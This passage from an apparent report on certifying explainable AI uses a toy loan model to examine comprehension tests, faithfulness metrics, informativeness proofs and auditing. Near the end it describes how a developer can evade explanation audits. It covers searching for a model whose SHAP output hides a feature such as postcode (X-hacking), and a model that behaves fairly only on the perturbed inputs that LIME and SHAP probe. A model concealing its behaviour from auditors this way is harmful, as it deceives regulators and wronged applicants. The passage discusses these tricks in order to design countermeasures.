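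A test of understanding avoids both problems. The table fills in the variables for the toy lender's letter to the applicant who has all three problems, and lists the decisions that remain.

| Part | Wording | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Adults who have applied for a personal loan, can read the language of the letter and have no training in lending or statistics | Whom to leave out |
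| Explained output | The refusal, and which changes to the three facts would have reversed it | Whether applicants need this aspect most |
| Context | One letter, ten minutes, no help | Whether people read such letters this way |
| Fit criterion | At least 90% of the audience can answer all four test questions correctly | Why 90%, and why these questions |
| Test | The assessor recruits 100 readers, and the letter passes if at least 96 of them answer all four correctly | How much risk of a wrong verdict to accept |

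The four questions are whether the lender would have accepted her without the missed payment, without the high debt, with a longer credit history, or with neither the missed payment nor the high debt. The assessor finds the answers by running the four altered applications through the model, which gives no, no, no and yes. The criterion requires all four answers to be right because a reader who says no every time gets three right. A reader who tosses a coin for each question still has a one-in-16 chance of getting all four right.

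The pass mark of 96 out of 100 readers comes from the same kind of calculation as the reactor test. If only 90% of the audience could answer all four questions, the chance of at least 96 readers succeeding would be about 2.4%. The chance of at least 95 succeeding would be 5.8%, just above the usual limit of 5%. The lender needs a margin here too, because a letter that 95% of the audience understand would pass only about 44% of the time, while one that 98% understand would pass about 95% of the time.

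These figures are exact, but they depend on the judgements in the last column. The arithmetic doesn't support choosing 90% over 80% or 99%. The harm from a misunderstanding might justify the choice, for example if an applicant spends a year clearing the wrong debt. The 10% of applicants who are allowed to fail are also unlikely to be a random sample. A letter could pass even if nobody with a weak grasp of the language understood it, as long as they made up only a few per cent of the readers.

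Lenders could also game the test. A lender that knows the four questions can print the four answers in its letter. That would make quite a good letter for this model, but with 40 facts there are too many possible changes to list, and the lender would be tempted to print only the answers that the assessor checks. The assessor should therefore draw applicants and questions at random and keep them secret, like the test demands for the reactor.

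### One certificate or many?

*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, concludes that explainability is "not an absolute requirement but relative". One could object that this makes certification hopeless, because no single certificate can declare a system explainable if the verdict depends on who is reading the explanation, what they want to know and where they are.

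Explanation quality depends on users, goals and contexts, but so does usability, and assessors test that anyway. Chazette and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that developers disagree about what usability means, with some taking it to mean long-term efficiency and others ease of use. A usability report therefore names the users and tasks it covers, and a certificate for explanations could do the same. It would state that refused applicants can tell from the lender's letter what would have reversed the decision, and it would make no claim about whether the letter meets auditors' needs.

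Setting a separate requirement for each combination of audience, aspect and context increases the number of tests. Three audiences, two aspects and two contexts make 12 combinations, and at 100 readers each the assessor would need 1,200 people. A lender would presumably pay to test only the combinations that its customers or the law required.

The comparison with usability is weaker for marking the test. Anyone watching a user try to book a train ticket can see whether she succeeds. To mark an explanation test, the assessor needs the right answers, which have to come from the model. Running the model again provides them for what-if questions. It isn't enough to establish why the model refused the applicant, because SHAP's result changes with the reference used for comparison.

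## How faithfulness is measured and why the measures disagree

Assessors try to measure faithfulness by experiment. They change an applicant's data, run the model again, and check whether the score moves as the explanation implies. This requires access to the model but no human readers, so software can do it for thousands of decisions, which makes faithfulness an obvious candidate for a technical test. The usual procedures work on explanations made up of numbers or a list of features, but a language model's written account of its own reasoning needs other tests.

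### Enough for a refusal, or needed for it

Two widely used measures apply to an explanation that names some features without putting numbers on them. DeYoung and colleagues devised both for text, where the features are words. If R is the set of named features and s(x) is the model's score for the input x, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them like this:

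sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are both good. The first means that the named features alone nearly reproduce the original score, and the second means that the score drops sharply without them.

Suppose the toy lender's letter may name only one fact, either the missed payment (A) or the short credit history (C). The applicant has all three problems and scores 0.9. With only the missed payment on her file, she would score 0.6, so {A} has a sufficiency of 0.3. With only the short history, she would score 0.1, so {C} has a sufficiency of 0.8. The letter that names the missed payment is clearly better.

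Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when we remove the named fact and keep the rest. Without the missed payment she still has high debt and still scores 0.9, so the comprehensiveness of {A} is 0. Without the short history she scores 0.6, so the comprehensiveness of {C} is 0.3. On this measure, the letter that names the short history is better.

Both results are arithmetically correct. A missed payment is enough for a refusal, but the model would have given this applicant the same score without one. Her short history did push her score up, though a short history isn't enough for a refusal. "The model refused her because of this" could reasonably mean either that the factor is enough for a refusal or that it changed her score, and an assessor can't say which letter is more faithful without choosing between those meanings.

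### Predicting the change in the score

Attributions claim more than a list does, because they put a number on each feature. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats those numbers as predictions:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here, I is a change to the input, which the assessor draws at random from a distribution she chooses. The part in square brackets is the actual fall in the score, and φ·I is the fall that the attributions φ predict. Lower infidelity is better. For the toy lender, φ·I is the sum of the attributions of the facts that the assessor removes.

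For this applicant, SHAP's attributions are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, while those from feature ablation are 0, 0 and 0.3. Feature ablation is a simpler method that removes each feature by itself and measures how far the score falls.

| Facts removed | Actual fall | SHAP predicts | Feature ablation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
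| A and C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Removing one fact at a time gives an infidelity of 0.063 for SHAP and a perfect 0 for feature ablation, but removing two at a time gives 0.04 for SHAP and 0.213 for feature ablation. Two assessors who agree on the formula can therefore reach opposite verdicts if they change the input differently.

Deletion and insertion curves, which come from work on images, test only the order in which an explanation ranks the features. For deletion, the assessor removes the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and adds up the model's scores along the way. A low total is good because it means the score fell early. For insertion, the assessor starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, and a high total is good. A and B are interchangeable in the toy model, so only three orders are distinct.

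| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.6 | 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.4 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.3 | 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.9 |

The order with the best insertion score has the worst deletion score.

The measures also disagree in an example from Shanklin and colleagues, so the disagreement is not peculiar to the toy lender, where two of the facts can stand in for each other. Their example has four features and a score of 20, and adding a feature never lowers the score. Each of the three explanations they compare is best on one measure. The first has the best infidelity (0, against 25.5 and 28), the second has the best sufficiency (13, against 19 and 14), and the third has the best comprehensiveness (19, against 14 and 15).

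### What it means to remove something

All these procedures remove features, but a model usually can't run with missing inputs, so the assessor has to replace them with a baseline, as SHAP does. So far we have counted a removed fact as absent. If we treat it as unknown instead, and average over both possibilities as in the second SHAP calculation, the sufficiency of {A} falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and that of {C} from 0.8 to 0.2. If a score must be at most 0.25 to pass, both letters fail when removed facts count as absent but pass when they count as unknown.

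Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters for images. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network. The 11 baselines across their experiments included adding random noise to the pixels, replacing them with a single value such as zero or the average, blurring or shuffling a small area, and keeping part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline. Deletion was just as unstable on a second network with a quite different design.

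Faithfulness measures can disagree even on a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one input has weight 2 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 5. Setting each input to zero changes the output by 2 and 5 respectively, so the second looks more important. Adding noise that averages 0.5 to each input changes the output by an average of 1 and 0.5, so the first looks more important. Attribution methods that report the weight times the value suit the zero baseline, while those that report the weight alone suit the noise baseline.

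The other difficulty is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a real lender's model uses income, monthly repayments and years in work, and an assessor "removes" income by setting it to zero for someone with a £900 mortgage payment and a 20-year career. Probably no applicant in the training data looked like that. Training rewards a model for accurate scores on the records in that data, and puts almost no constraint on its scores for impossible records. If the score jumps, income may have mattered to the decision, or the record may have become nonsense. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Hooker and colleagues showed that this second effect can account for all of an explanation's apparent faithfulness.

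Picard and colleagues checked how far the altered photographs were from the training images, as the network represents them. Insertion had given much steadier rankings than deletion, but it starts from an image that is entirely baseline, and on average 80% of the score built up while the image was still far from the training data. A method could therefore score well simply by making the image look normal again in a few steps.

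They also found a trade-off among the existing baselines, in which those that erased more information produced stranger images. Using a generative model to fill the gap with something realistic doesn't solve this. Their example is a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the assessor removes the snow, the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with snow again.

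They propose computing a baseline image for each network that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This baseline does better on the trade-off but has drawbacks for a certifier. Two vendors' products would be tested against different baselines, and because the computation isn't guaranteed to find the best image, two laboratories could end up with different images for the same network.

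Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, trains a new model on the altered inputs so that they are not strange to it. The assessor uses the explanation method to find the most important features in every record, say the top 30%, and blanks them out. She then trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. She repeats this with a random 30% blanked out. If the explanations picked out features that matter, accuracy should fall much further in the first case. A companion test, keep-and-retrain, keeps only the top features and checks that a new model can still learn from them.

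*Local Additive Feature Attribution* rates ROAR among the more defensible criteria, although it takes a lot of computation because the assessor must retrain the model for each percentage she wants to test. But she then measures the accuracy of a retrained model, not the one that refused the applicant. Suppose that nearly everyone with a missed payment also has high debt, and that the lender's model uses only missed payments. The retrained model can use high debt instead and lose hardly any accuracy, so a correct explanation would score badly. ROAR also produces one result for a method over a whole dataset, so it might help an assessor choose between SHAP and a rival, but it can't show whether a particular letter is right.

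### How well the measures agree

If these measures were all imperfect ways of measuring the same thing, they would at least roughly agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed two tests of this from psychology, where researchers use such tests to check questionnaires. Both use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The first test checks whether images that score high with one explanation method also score high with others. The second, internal consistency, checks whether different measures rank a single method's explanations in the same order. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the measures they examined did not capture a single notion of faithfulness.

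The disagreement largely persists with newer measures and models. *DocXEval* (2026) compared measures on models that read documents. One faithfulness measure correlated moderately with others, at around 0.5 to 0.65, while infidelity and a measure called monotonicity showed no correlation with the rest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a measure that builds a small model from the explanations and tests how well it predicts the original model's output on new cases. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, the new measure's ranking of four explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.433 with the ranking by infidelity and 0.452 with the ranking by another established measure. With only four methods, a correlation of 0.4 can mean that the method ranked third by one measure is ranked first by the other.

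Loan applications are tabular data, so the most relevant evidence comes from Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They trained three types of model on each of 32 datasets, then explained a sample of cases with feature ablation, a version of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for slightly altered copies of the case. They scored the explanations with two faithfulness measures. Faithfulness Estimate removes features and correlates the change in the prediction with the attributions, and a perfect score is 1. Selectivity works like a deletion curve and runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

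The table gives average results for models in one performance band (F1 scores of 65–70%), on cases that all three models classified correctly.

| Explanation method | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.848 | 0.502 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.439 | 0.512 |
| LIME | 0.184 | 0.503 |

The first measure shows a clear best and a clear worst, but the second shows almost no difference between them, and most of the other performance bands look similar.

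Feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1 on Faithfulness Estimate. Pereira and colleagues suggest that this is because the method and the measure use similar logic, since both replace features with a baseline and record what happens. Feature ablation likewise got a perfect infidelity score in the toy lender example, because the assessor removed one fact at a time and so was in effect repeating the method's own calculation. A lender that knows the measure in advance can therefore choose the explanation method that computes it and get an excellent score without finding out whether the explanations are good.

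Agreement between measures wouldn't show that they are valid either. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out that consistent results are necessary for validity but not sufficient. For example, ten measures that all used the same unsuitable baseline would presumably agree quite well.

### Marking against a known answer

Another approach is to build a model whose workings are known in advance and check the explanations against them. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand. Each network does one simple thing, such as adding up its inputs, letting one feature cancel another, or computing a logical "or". The researchers ran seven attribution methods on 1,000 test cases per network, repeated this five times, and for most networks measured the mean squared difference between each method's attributions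 and the correct ones.

When the network only added up its inputs, every method had an error of 0.005 or less. On the "or" network, two methods made no error, while Shapley value sampling had an error of 0.010, Kernel SHAP had 0.352, and a method that multiplies each input by its gradient had 3.287. When features could cancel each other, every method made some error, and Kernel SHAP did worst with 0.470, compared with 0.055 for Shapley value sampling. That gap is worrying because both methods estimate Shapley values from a limited sample of feature combinations. A lender could truthfully say that it used Shapley values and still report numbers far from the correct values.

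These tests are also good at catching bugs. One network had some inputs that couldn't affect which class it predicted, so their attributions should have been zero. When Lee and colleagues ran the attribution method DeepLIFT on this network using Captum, a popular software library, the average error was 62.9. Captum applied a normalisation step in a different place from where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended. The error fell to zero once Lee and colleagues followed the recommendation.

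Lee and colleagues derived the benchmark's right answers by replacing inputs with a baseline, in most cases zero, which brings back the choice of baseline that the benchmark was supposed to avoid. Even though we know the toy lender's formula, we still have at least three candidates for the attribution of the missed payment: 0.3, 0.0875 and 0. We can use the formula to calculate the output for any input, but it doesn't determine how to divide 0.8 among three facts. A benchmark is easiest to defend when nearly everyone would accept its answer, for example that a feature the model never uses should get zero. A certificate could reasonably require software to pass tests of that kind, but passing them wouldn't show that the software handles harder cases correctly.

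It is also unclear how well results carry over to real models. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a method may perform differently elsewhere than on their handmade networks. Tomsett and colleagues had tried a similar approach with artificial images and found it of limited use because it worked only with very simple models, whose results didn't match those from more complex ones.

### Three choices that faithfulness leaves open

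To explain the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues break a measure of faithfulness into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the assessor runs the model. The assessment rule determines what counts as a good result for each comparison. The aggregation combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, the input without the named features, and its rule is that a bigger fall in the model's output is better. Infidelity uses many comparisons, its rule penalises the squared error of each prediction, and its aggregation is the mean. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. ROAR doesn't fit, because it changes the model as well as the input.

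They argue that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and that explanations of these kinds don't contain one. "Missed payment, 0.3" could be a prediction about the effect of clearing the missed payment, which is false for our applicant, or a statement about its share of the blame, which is true if SHAP's way of dividing the blame is right. It could also mean only that the missed payment belongs on a short list of reasons. Someone who asks for a faithful explanation hasn't specified which of these it should get right, compared with what, or how strictly. Measures based on different answers to these questions will disagree even if each works perfectly.

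*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several measures and reporting where they conflict. That is sensible for a researcher, but a certifier has to say yes or no. On Shanklin and colleagues' account, the certifier should work out what the explanation claims in its particular setting and use the measure that tests that claim.

Others draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote a study of graph neural networks (models for data such as molecules and social networks) that questions whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for these models. They also quote a study that finds some measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

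Shanklin and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument in the lender's case. If the letter claims that the short credit history is the only fact whose removal would lower her score, anyone with access to the model can check by removing each fact in turn. The claim is true, and the result doesn't depend on how one divides responsibility for the score among the facts. The sceptics are right that engineers can't aim for "faithful" without a more precise definition, but the same was true of "secure" until somebody specified a probability of unauthorised access.

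Context doesn't settle every choice, however. In Shanklin and colleagues' own test case, the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants, they find good grounds for some choices but none that settle others. Their account also doesn't help with errors that remain after everyone has agreed on the question, such as those caused by strange inputs or poor estimates. They admit that the choice of baseline could be part of the question or a source of such errors. With loans, it is usually part of the question. An applicant can sensibly ask why they were refused when someone with a clean file is accepted, or when someone just over the threshold is accepted, and these questions call for different baselines. With photographs, hardly anyone wants to know why the network's output for a husky differs from its output for a grey rectangle. The grey is only an attempt to erase something, and if black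 gives a different answer, at least one of the attempts has failed. The image results therefore look more damaging for image explanations than for refusal letters.

### Where a pass mark could come from

None of these studies justifies a threshold by the harm it would prevent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes an example model report for a credit-risk system, with an infidelity of 0.012 for random noise of a stated size. The example includes no standard for judging whether 0.012 is good enough, and no estimate of what would happen to borrowers if it were 0.12. Infidelity also depends on the units of the scores. If the toy lender expressed its scores as percentages, SHAP's infidelity of 0.063 would become 633, although the explanation would be the same.

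For airliners, engineers can use the failure rate to calculate the expected number of accidents in a fleet. A similar calculation for explanations would require knowing how often applicants act on a wrong explanation at each level of infidelity, and how much it harms them. The measures are not well suited to this because they track the model's score rather than the decision the applicant cares about.

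Comparing each product with the market, the fallback for code quality, would be harder to defend for faithfulness as long as competitors' ranking depends on the baseline. A scheme that fixed one baseline could award its stars consistently, but a vendor near the bottom could fairly object that an equally good baseline would have put it near the top.

Counting failures is more promising. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines faithfulness as a rule that an explanation either satisfies or violates. If one feature has a larger attribution than another, changing it should move the prediction more than changing the other by the same amount. The paper's faithfulness score is the share of cases in which the feature with the largest attribution moves the prediction more than the feature with the smallest. SHAP's explanation for our applicant violates the rule because the missed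 payment has a larger attribution than the short history, but removing it doesn't change the prediction.

An assessor could then repeat the reactor test, with 2,995 randomly chosen applications in place of the demands. People can also debate a failure rate in terms of harm, because each violation is a letter that may lead somebody to fix the wrong problem first. However, the score ignores every feature between the top and bottom ones, and the rule assumes one particular reading of what attributions mean. A lender that used SHAP to divide responsibility among features could object that it made no promise in its letters about the effect of changing one fact at a time.

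### Getting the same score in two laboratories

Repeatability is the easier half of the second condition, since a computer given the same instructions will repeat a calculation exactly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It includes the model and its output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the sampling, the random seeds, and the measures of faithfulness and stability. Researchers who follow the checklist report their choices but are free to choose as they like. A certification scheme would have to prescribe those choices.

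| What the scheme has to fix | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The model version, and whether to test the score or the decision | Removing C lowers our applicant's score by 0.3 but doesn't change the decision |
| What counts as one feature | One laboratory tests "credit history" as a whole, while the other tests each of its five components |
| The claim and the formula that tests it | {A} wins on sufficiency and {C} on comprehensiveness |
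| The baseline | The sufficiency of {C} is 0.8 or 0.2 |
| Which features to remove together, and how often | SHAP loses to feature ablation with single removals and beats it with pairs |
| The software version, sample size and random seeds | DeepLIFT has an error of 62.9 or zero |
| The test cases, and how to combine their results | LIME's average of 0.184 in Pereira and colleagues' study covers results from −0.336 to 0.979 |

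The last row is a question of policy as much as statistics. An average lets a lender offset very bad explanations with very good ones, which doesn't help the people who get the bad ones. A limit on the share of explanations that fall below a set level would protect them better, but it requires justifying both the share and the level, while an average requires justifying only one number.

The lender shouldn't fill in the left-hand column. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that people can get the result they want by adjusting an evaluation's parameters or tuning explanations to one measure. With five measures and 11 baselines, a lender could compute 55 scores in private and submit the most favorable one with a defensible reason for choosing it. The assessor therefore has to settle the claim, the formula and the baseline before anyone sees a score.

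## What an explanation can prove about a complex model

An explanation can pass a faithfulness test without informing its reader. Suppose the lender's letter consisted of one sentence, "The model refused your application." Günther and colleagues point out that an explanation that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but useless. They ask what a recipient can conclude about cases other than her own. This matters to a refused applicant because, to plan a new application, she has to predict how the model will treat a slightly different one.

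### What an explanation rules out

Their definition of informativeness starts from what the recipient already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above £20,000, and each route through the questions ends in a leaf with a score. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any route. The definition has four steps:

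1. List all the models of the known kind that give this applicant her score.
2. Cross out those for which her explanation would be wrong.
3. Draw a random sample of other applicants, and note every combination of scores that the models could give them, before and after the crossing out.
4. Call the explanation informative if, with a probability above zero, the remaining models allow fewer combinations.

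SHAP's explanation of the toy lender is informative in this sense. If the applicant knows that her score is 0.9 and that the baseline is a clean file, she can infer from attributions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 that a clean file scores 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. But the toy lender has only eight possible applicants, and the results are much worse with features such as income, which can take a huge number of values.

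The table covers four kinds of explanation. A gradient shows how fast the score changes as each feature increases slightly. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below £20,000 and debt above £5,000", together with the share of applicants who match it and get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
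| SHAP | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual: some accepted record | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual: the nearest accepted record | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

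The nearest accepted record proves more about the model than other counterfactuals do, because it implies that the model refuses everyone closer to the applicant. Any other accepted record shows only the model's decision on that record. In practice, software searches for counterfactuals with a heuristic method that isn't guaranteed to find the nearest one.

### Why the same SHAP values fit so many models

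The proof for SHAP is easiest to follow with two features. Suppose a lender's decision tree uses only income and debt, and an applicant has an income of £30,000 and a debt of £5,000. In the common version of SHAP, removing a feature means averaging the score over the values that feature takes in the population. Her two SHAP values then depend on only four numbers: her own score, the average score if everyone had her income, the average score if everyone had her debt, and the average score overall.

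On a chart with income and debt as its axes, the average for her income uses only the line where income is exactly £30,000. The average for her debt uses only the line where debt is exactly £5,000. This leaves the rest of the chart almost free:

1. Draw a sample of 1,000 other applicants. If income and debt are continuous, the probability that any of them lies exactly on one of the two lines is zero.
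2. Draw a strip around each line, narrow enough to miss all 1,000, and keep the tree's scores inside the strips.
3. Put a tiny box around each of the 1,000 and give each box any score at all.
4. Adjust the scores in the remaining space until the overall average is back where it was.

The new tree gives our applicant the same score and the same SHAP values, yet it can accept or refuse the 1,000 others in any pattern, so her explanation doesn't rule out any of those patterns. More letters wouldn't help, because the construction works for any finite number of SHAP explanations. The construction needs a very deep tree, with separate leaves for the strips and boxes, so a limit on depth blocks it.

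One can object that no sensible training procedure would produce such a tree. Günther and colleagues concede in their paper on Explanation Cards that a bank is unlikely to use a strange model, but reply that the applicant can't take this for granted. The reply is a good one for certification, since a certificate exists to replace such assumptions. The proof's assumption of continuous data is a weaker point. Lenders record many facts as yes or no, or in whole numbers, so applicants often share values and the proof doesn't carry over directly.

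Informativeness is also a very easy standard to meet. Suppose the lender guarantees that its tree has a depth of at most 10, and so at most 1,024 leaves. Her refusal uses up one leaf, so the tree could still give any scores to 1,023 other applicants. A counterfactual uses up a second leaf and reduces that number to 1,022. It therefore counts as informative, although it tells her almost nothing. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much an explanation reveals to future work, so an assessor could use their definition to reject an uninformative explanation, but not to decide how informative an explanation must be to pass.

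### Better than a coin toss?

An applicant usually has a specific question, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower her chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a test with two possible answers. The applicant sees the attribution for income and picks an answer. The paper measures how often she is right when the first answer is true and how often when the second is true, in each case for the least favorable model. If she guesses, the two rates always add up to 100%. For example, tossing a coin gets 50% on both, and always giving the same answer gets 100% on one and 0% on the other.

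The theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness (also called local accuracy) means that the attributions and the reference add up to the score. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would give it. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from a baseline to the input. The two rates can't add up to more than 100% for any such method when the model class is about as flexible as ordinary neural networks.

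This is because these methods also depend on how the model scores people very different from the applicant. For any combination of attribution and behavior near the applicant, some model produces it. For example, one model's score may rise with income near £30,000 while another's falls, but a suitable adjustment at much higher incomes gives income the same SHAP value in both.

Günther and colleagues' result on informativeness concerns whether the whole explanation rules out anything at all, while Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether one attribution helps with one chosen question. For example, the gradient is uninformative for differentiable functions in general, yet Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly detects whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the score. The two results are compatible because a range that small may not contain any other applicant.

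A worst-case theorem could be harmless in practice, so they also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested how well explanation methods could predict whether raising or lowering a feature within 10% of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but nobody could have known in advance which ones.

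*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attribution to groups can succeed. In the toy lender, missed payment and high debt would make a natural group, since removing both lowers the score by 0.8 and removing either alone leaves it unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. Suppose the score can't change faster than some limit L, and an auditor wants to know whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the score by ε. If she runs the model on n random changes, she detects a real effect with probability

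1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

and never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give her a 92% chance. For ten features changed together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost at roughly 20,000 runs, and it grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Choosing a model for its explanations

The example so far has assumed an honest lender. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may challenge it. The bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest, and it can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself.

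These choices allow many different explanations. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. Bordt and colleagues also found that the SHAP explanations for a cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same classifier trained on random labels.

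A certification scheme can prescribe the explanation method, settings and reference data, but it can't easily prescribe the model, so a developer could choose a model for the explanation it produces. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, ran an automated model-building tool for an hour on each of 23 datasets and kept the models that were more accurate than a standard one. They then checked whether the standard model's most important feature, according to SHAP, was still in the top three. It stayed there in all the more accurate models for about a third of the datasets, and dropped out of the top three in nearly all of them for a similar share. A deliberate search for a model with the desired explanation took six minutes on average on the datasets where it was possible. Datasets whose features carry overlapping information are the most vulnerable to this kind of search.

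A lender could use such a search to find a model in which a feature such as postcode appears unimportant. Every explanation would be faithful to the model in use, so no faithfulness test would detect the search. Sharma and colleagues compare the practice to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that worked. Scientists discourage p-hacking by registering their analysis in advance. An assessor could require the lender to register its selection procedure in advance and keep a record of every model it trained.

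Other manipulations give a false picture of the model. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered records, many of which look unlike any real applicant, so a model can treat them differently. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built an unfair model that switches to fair-looking predictions on such records, which Sharma and colleagues liken to carmakers cheating emissions tests. The explanation software then reports harmless reasons even though it works as intended.

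### Auditing from a pile of letters

A consumer group might hope to expose false explanations by comparing many applicants' letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many letters the group would need. In their framework, an explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. The auditor sees a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, but can't run the model.

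An assessor can check each demand in the reactor test on its own, but an auditor can check a letter of this kind only against other applicants who fall inside its region. The number of letters she needs therefore depends on the share of the population in the smallest region, λ, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call locality. That number grows roughly as 1/λ, whatever method she uses. If λ is one in 1,000, a sample of 2,995 letters would include about three people from the smallest region, and she would need about 100,000 letters to include 100.

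The region an explanation covers can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with d features in which a linear rule either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that maximum coverage is less than one person in a billion. The example is artificial, and they think anchors on data with few features remain auditable. The framework does not cover SHAP because SHAP specifies no region in which its numbers should hold, but this does not make SHAP easier to audit.

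An auditor who can run the model can make up records inside the region and test those instead of waiting for suitable applicants. If the rule holds for 299 random records, she can be 95% confident that it holds for at least 99% of the region, however few real applicants fall in it (0.99^299 is just under 0.05). But she needs a realistic way to make up the records. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, but leave open exactly what kind.

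### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called post-hoc explanations of high-stakes decisions "misleading and often wrong" and urged the use of interpretable models instead. With a small decision tree, the explanation is the path the applicant's data took through the tree. An additive model adds up one curve per feature, and the lender can publish the curves. An applicant's SHAP value for a feature is then the height of that feature's curve above its average. Günther and colleagues prove that one applicant's SHAP values are uninformative if the curves may be arbitrarily jagged, so publishing only those values isn't enough.

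The toy lender could switch to a readable model without changing any of its decisions. It refuses everyone with a missed payment or high debt and accepts everyone else, so a single rule reproduces all eight decisions. A short credit history never changes a decision, although it came first in one of the SHAP calculations. But the lender would lose the scores, which it might want for setting interest rates.

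On harder problems, a readable model may be less accurate. How often this happens has to be tested on each dataset. Having many equally accurate models to choose from makes X-hacking possible, but it also makes it more likely that one of them is readable. Even a readable model can be too large to understand as a whole. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, anyone can follow one route of ten questions, but hardly anyone can survey the entire tree. Publishing the model also reveals trade secrets and may help applicants game it. The lender can still pick the readable model that looks best, though everyone can then see which one it picked. Bordt and colleagues consider interpretable or otherwise constrained models the only solution if society won't grant the lender any discretion.

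### Reasons that settle the decision

A lender with a more complex model can try to prove that its reasons are logically sufficient, meaning they guarantee the decision whatever else is true of the applicant. Such reasons form an anchor without exceptions, established by proof instead of sampling. In the toy lender, a missed payment is sufficient for refusal because all four possible applicants with a missed payment are refused, with scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9.

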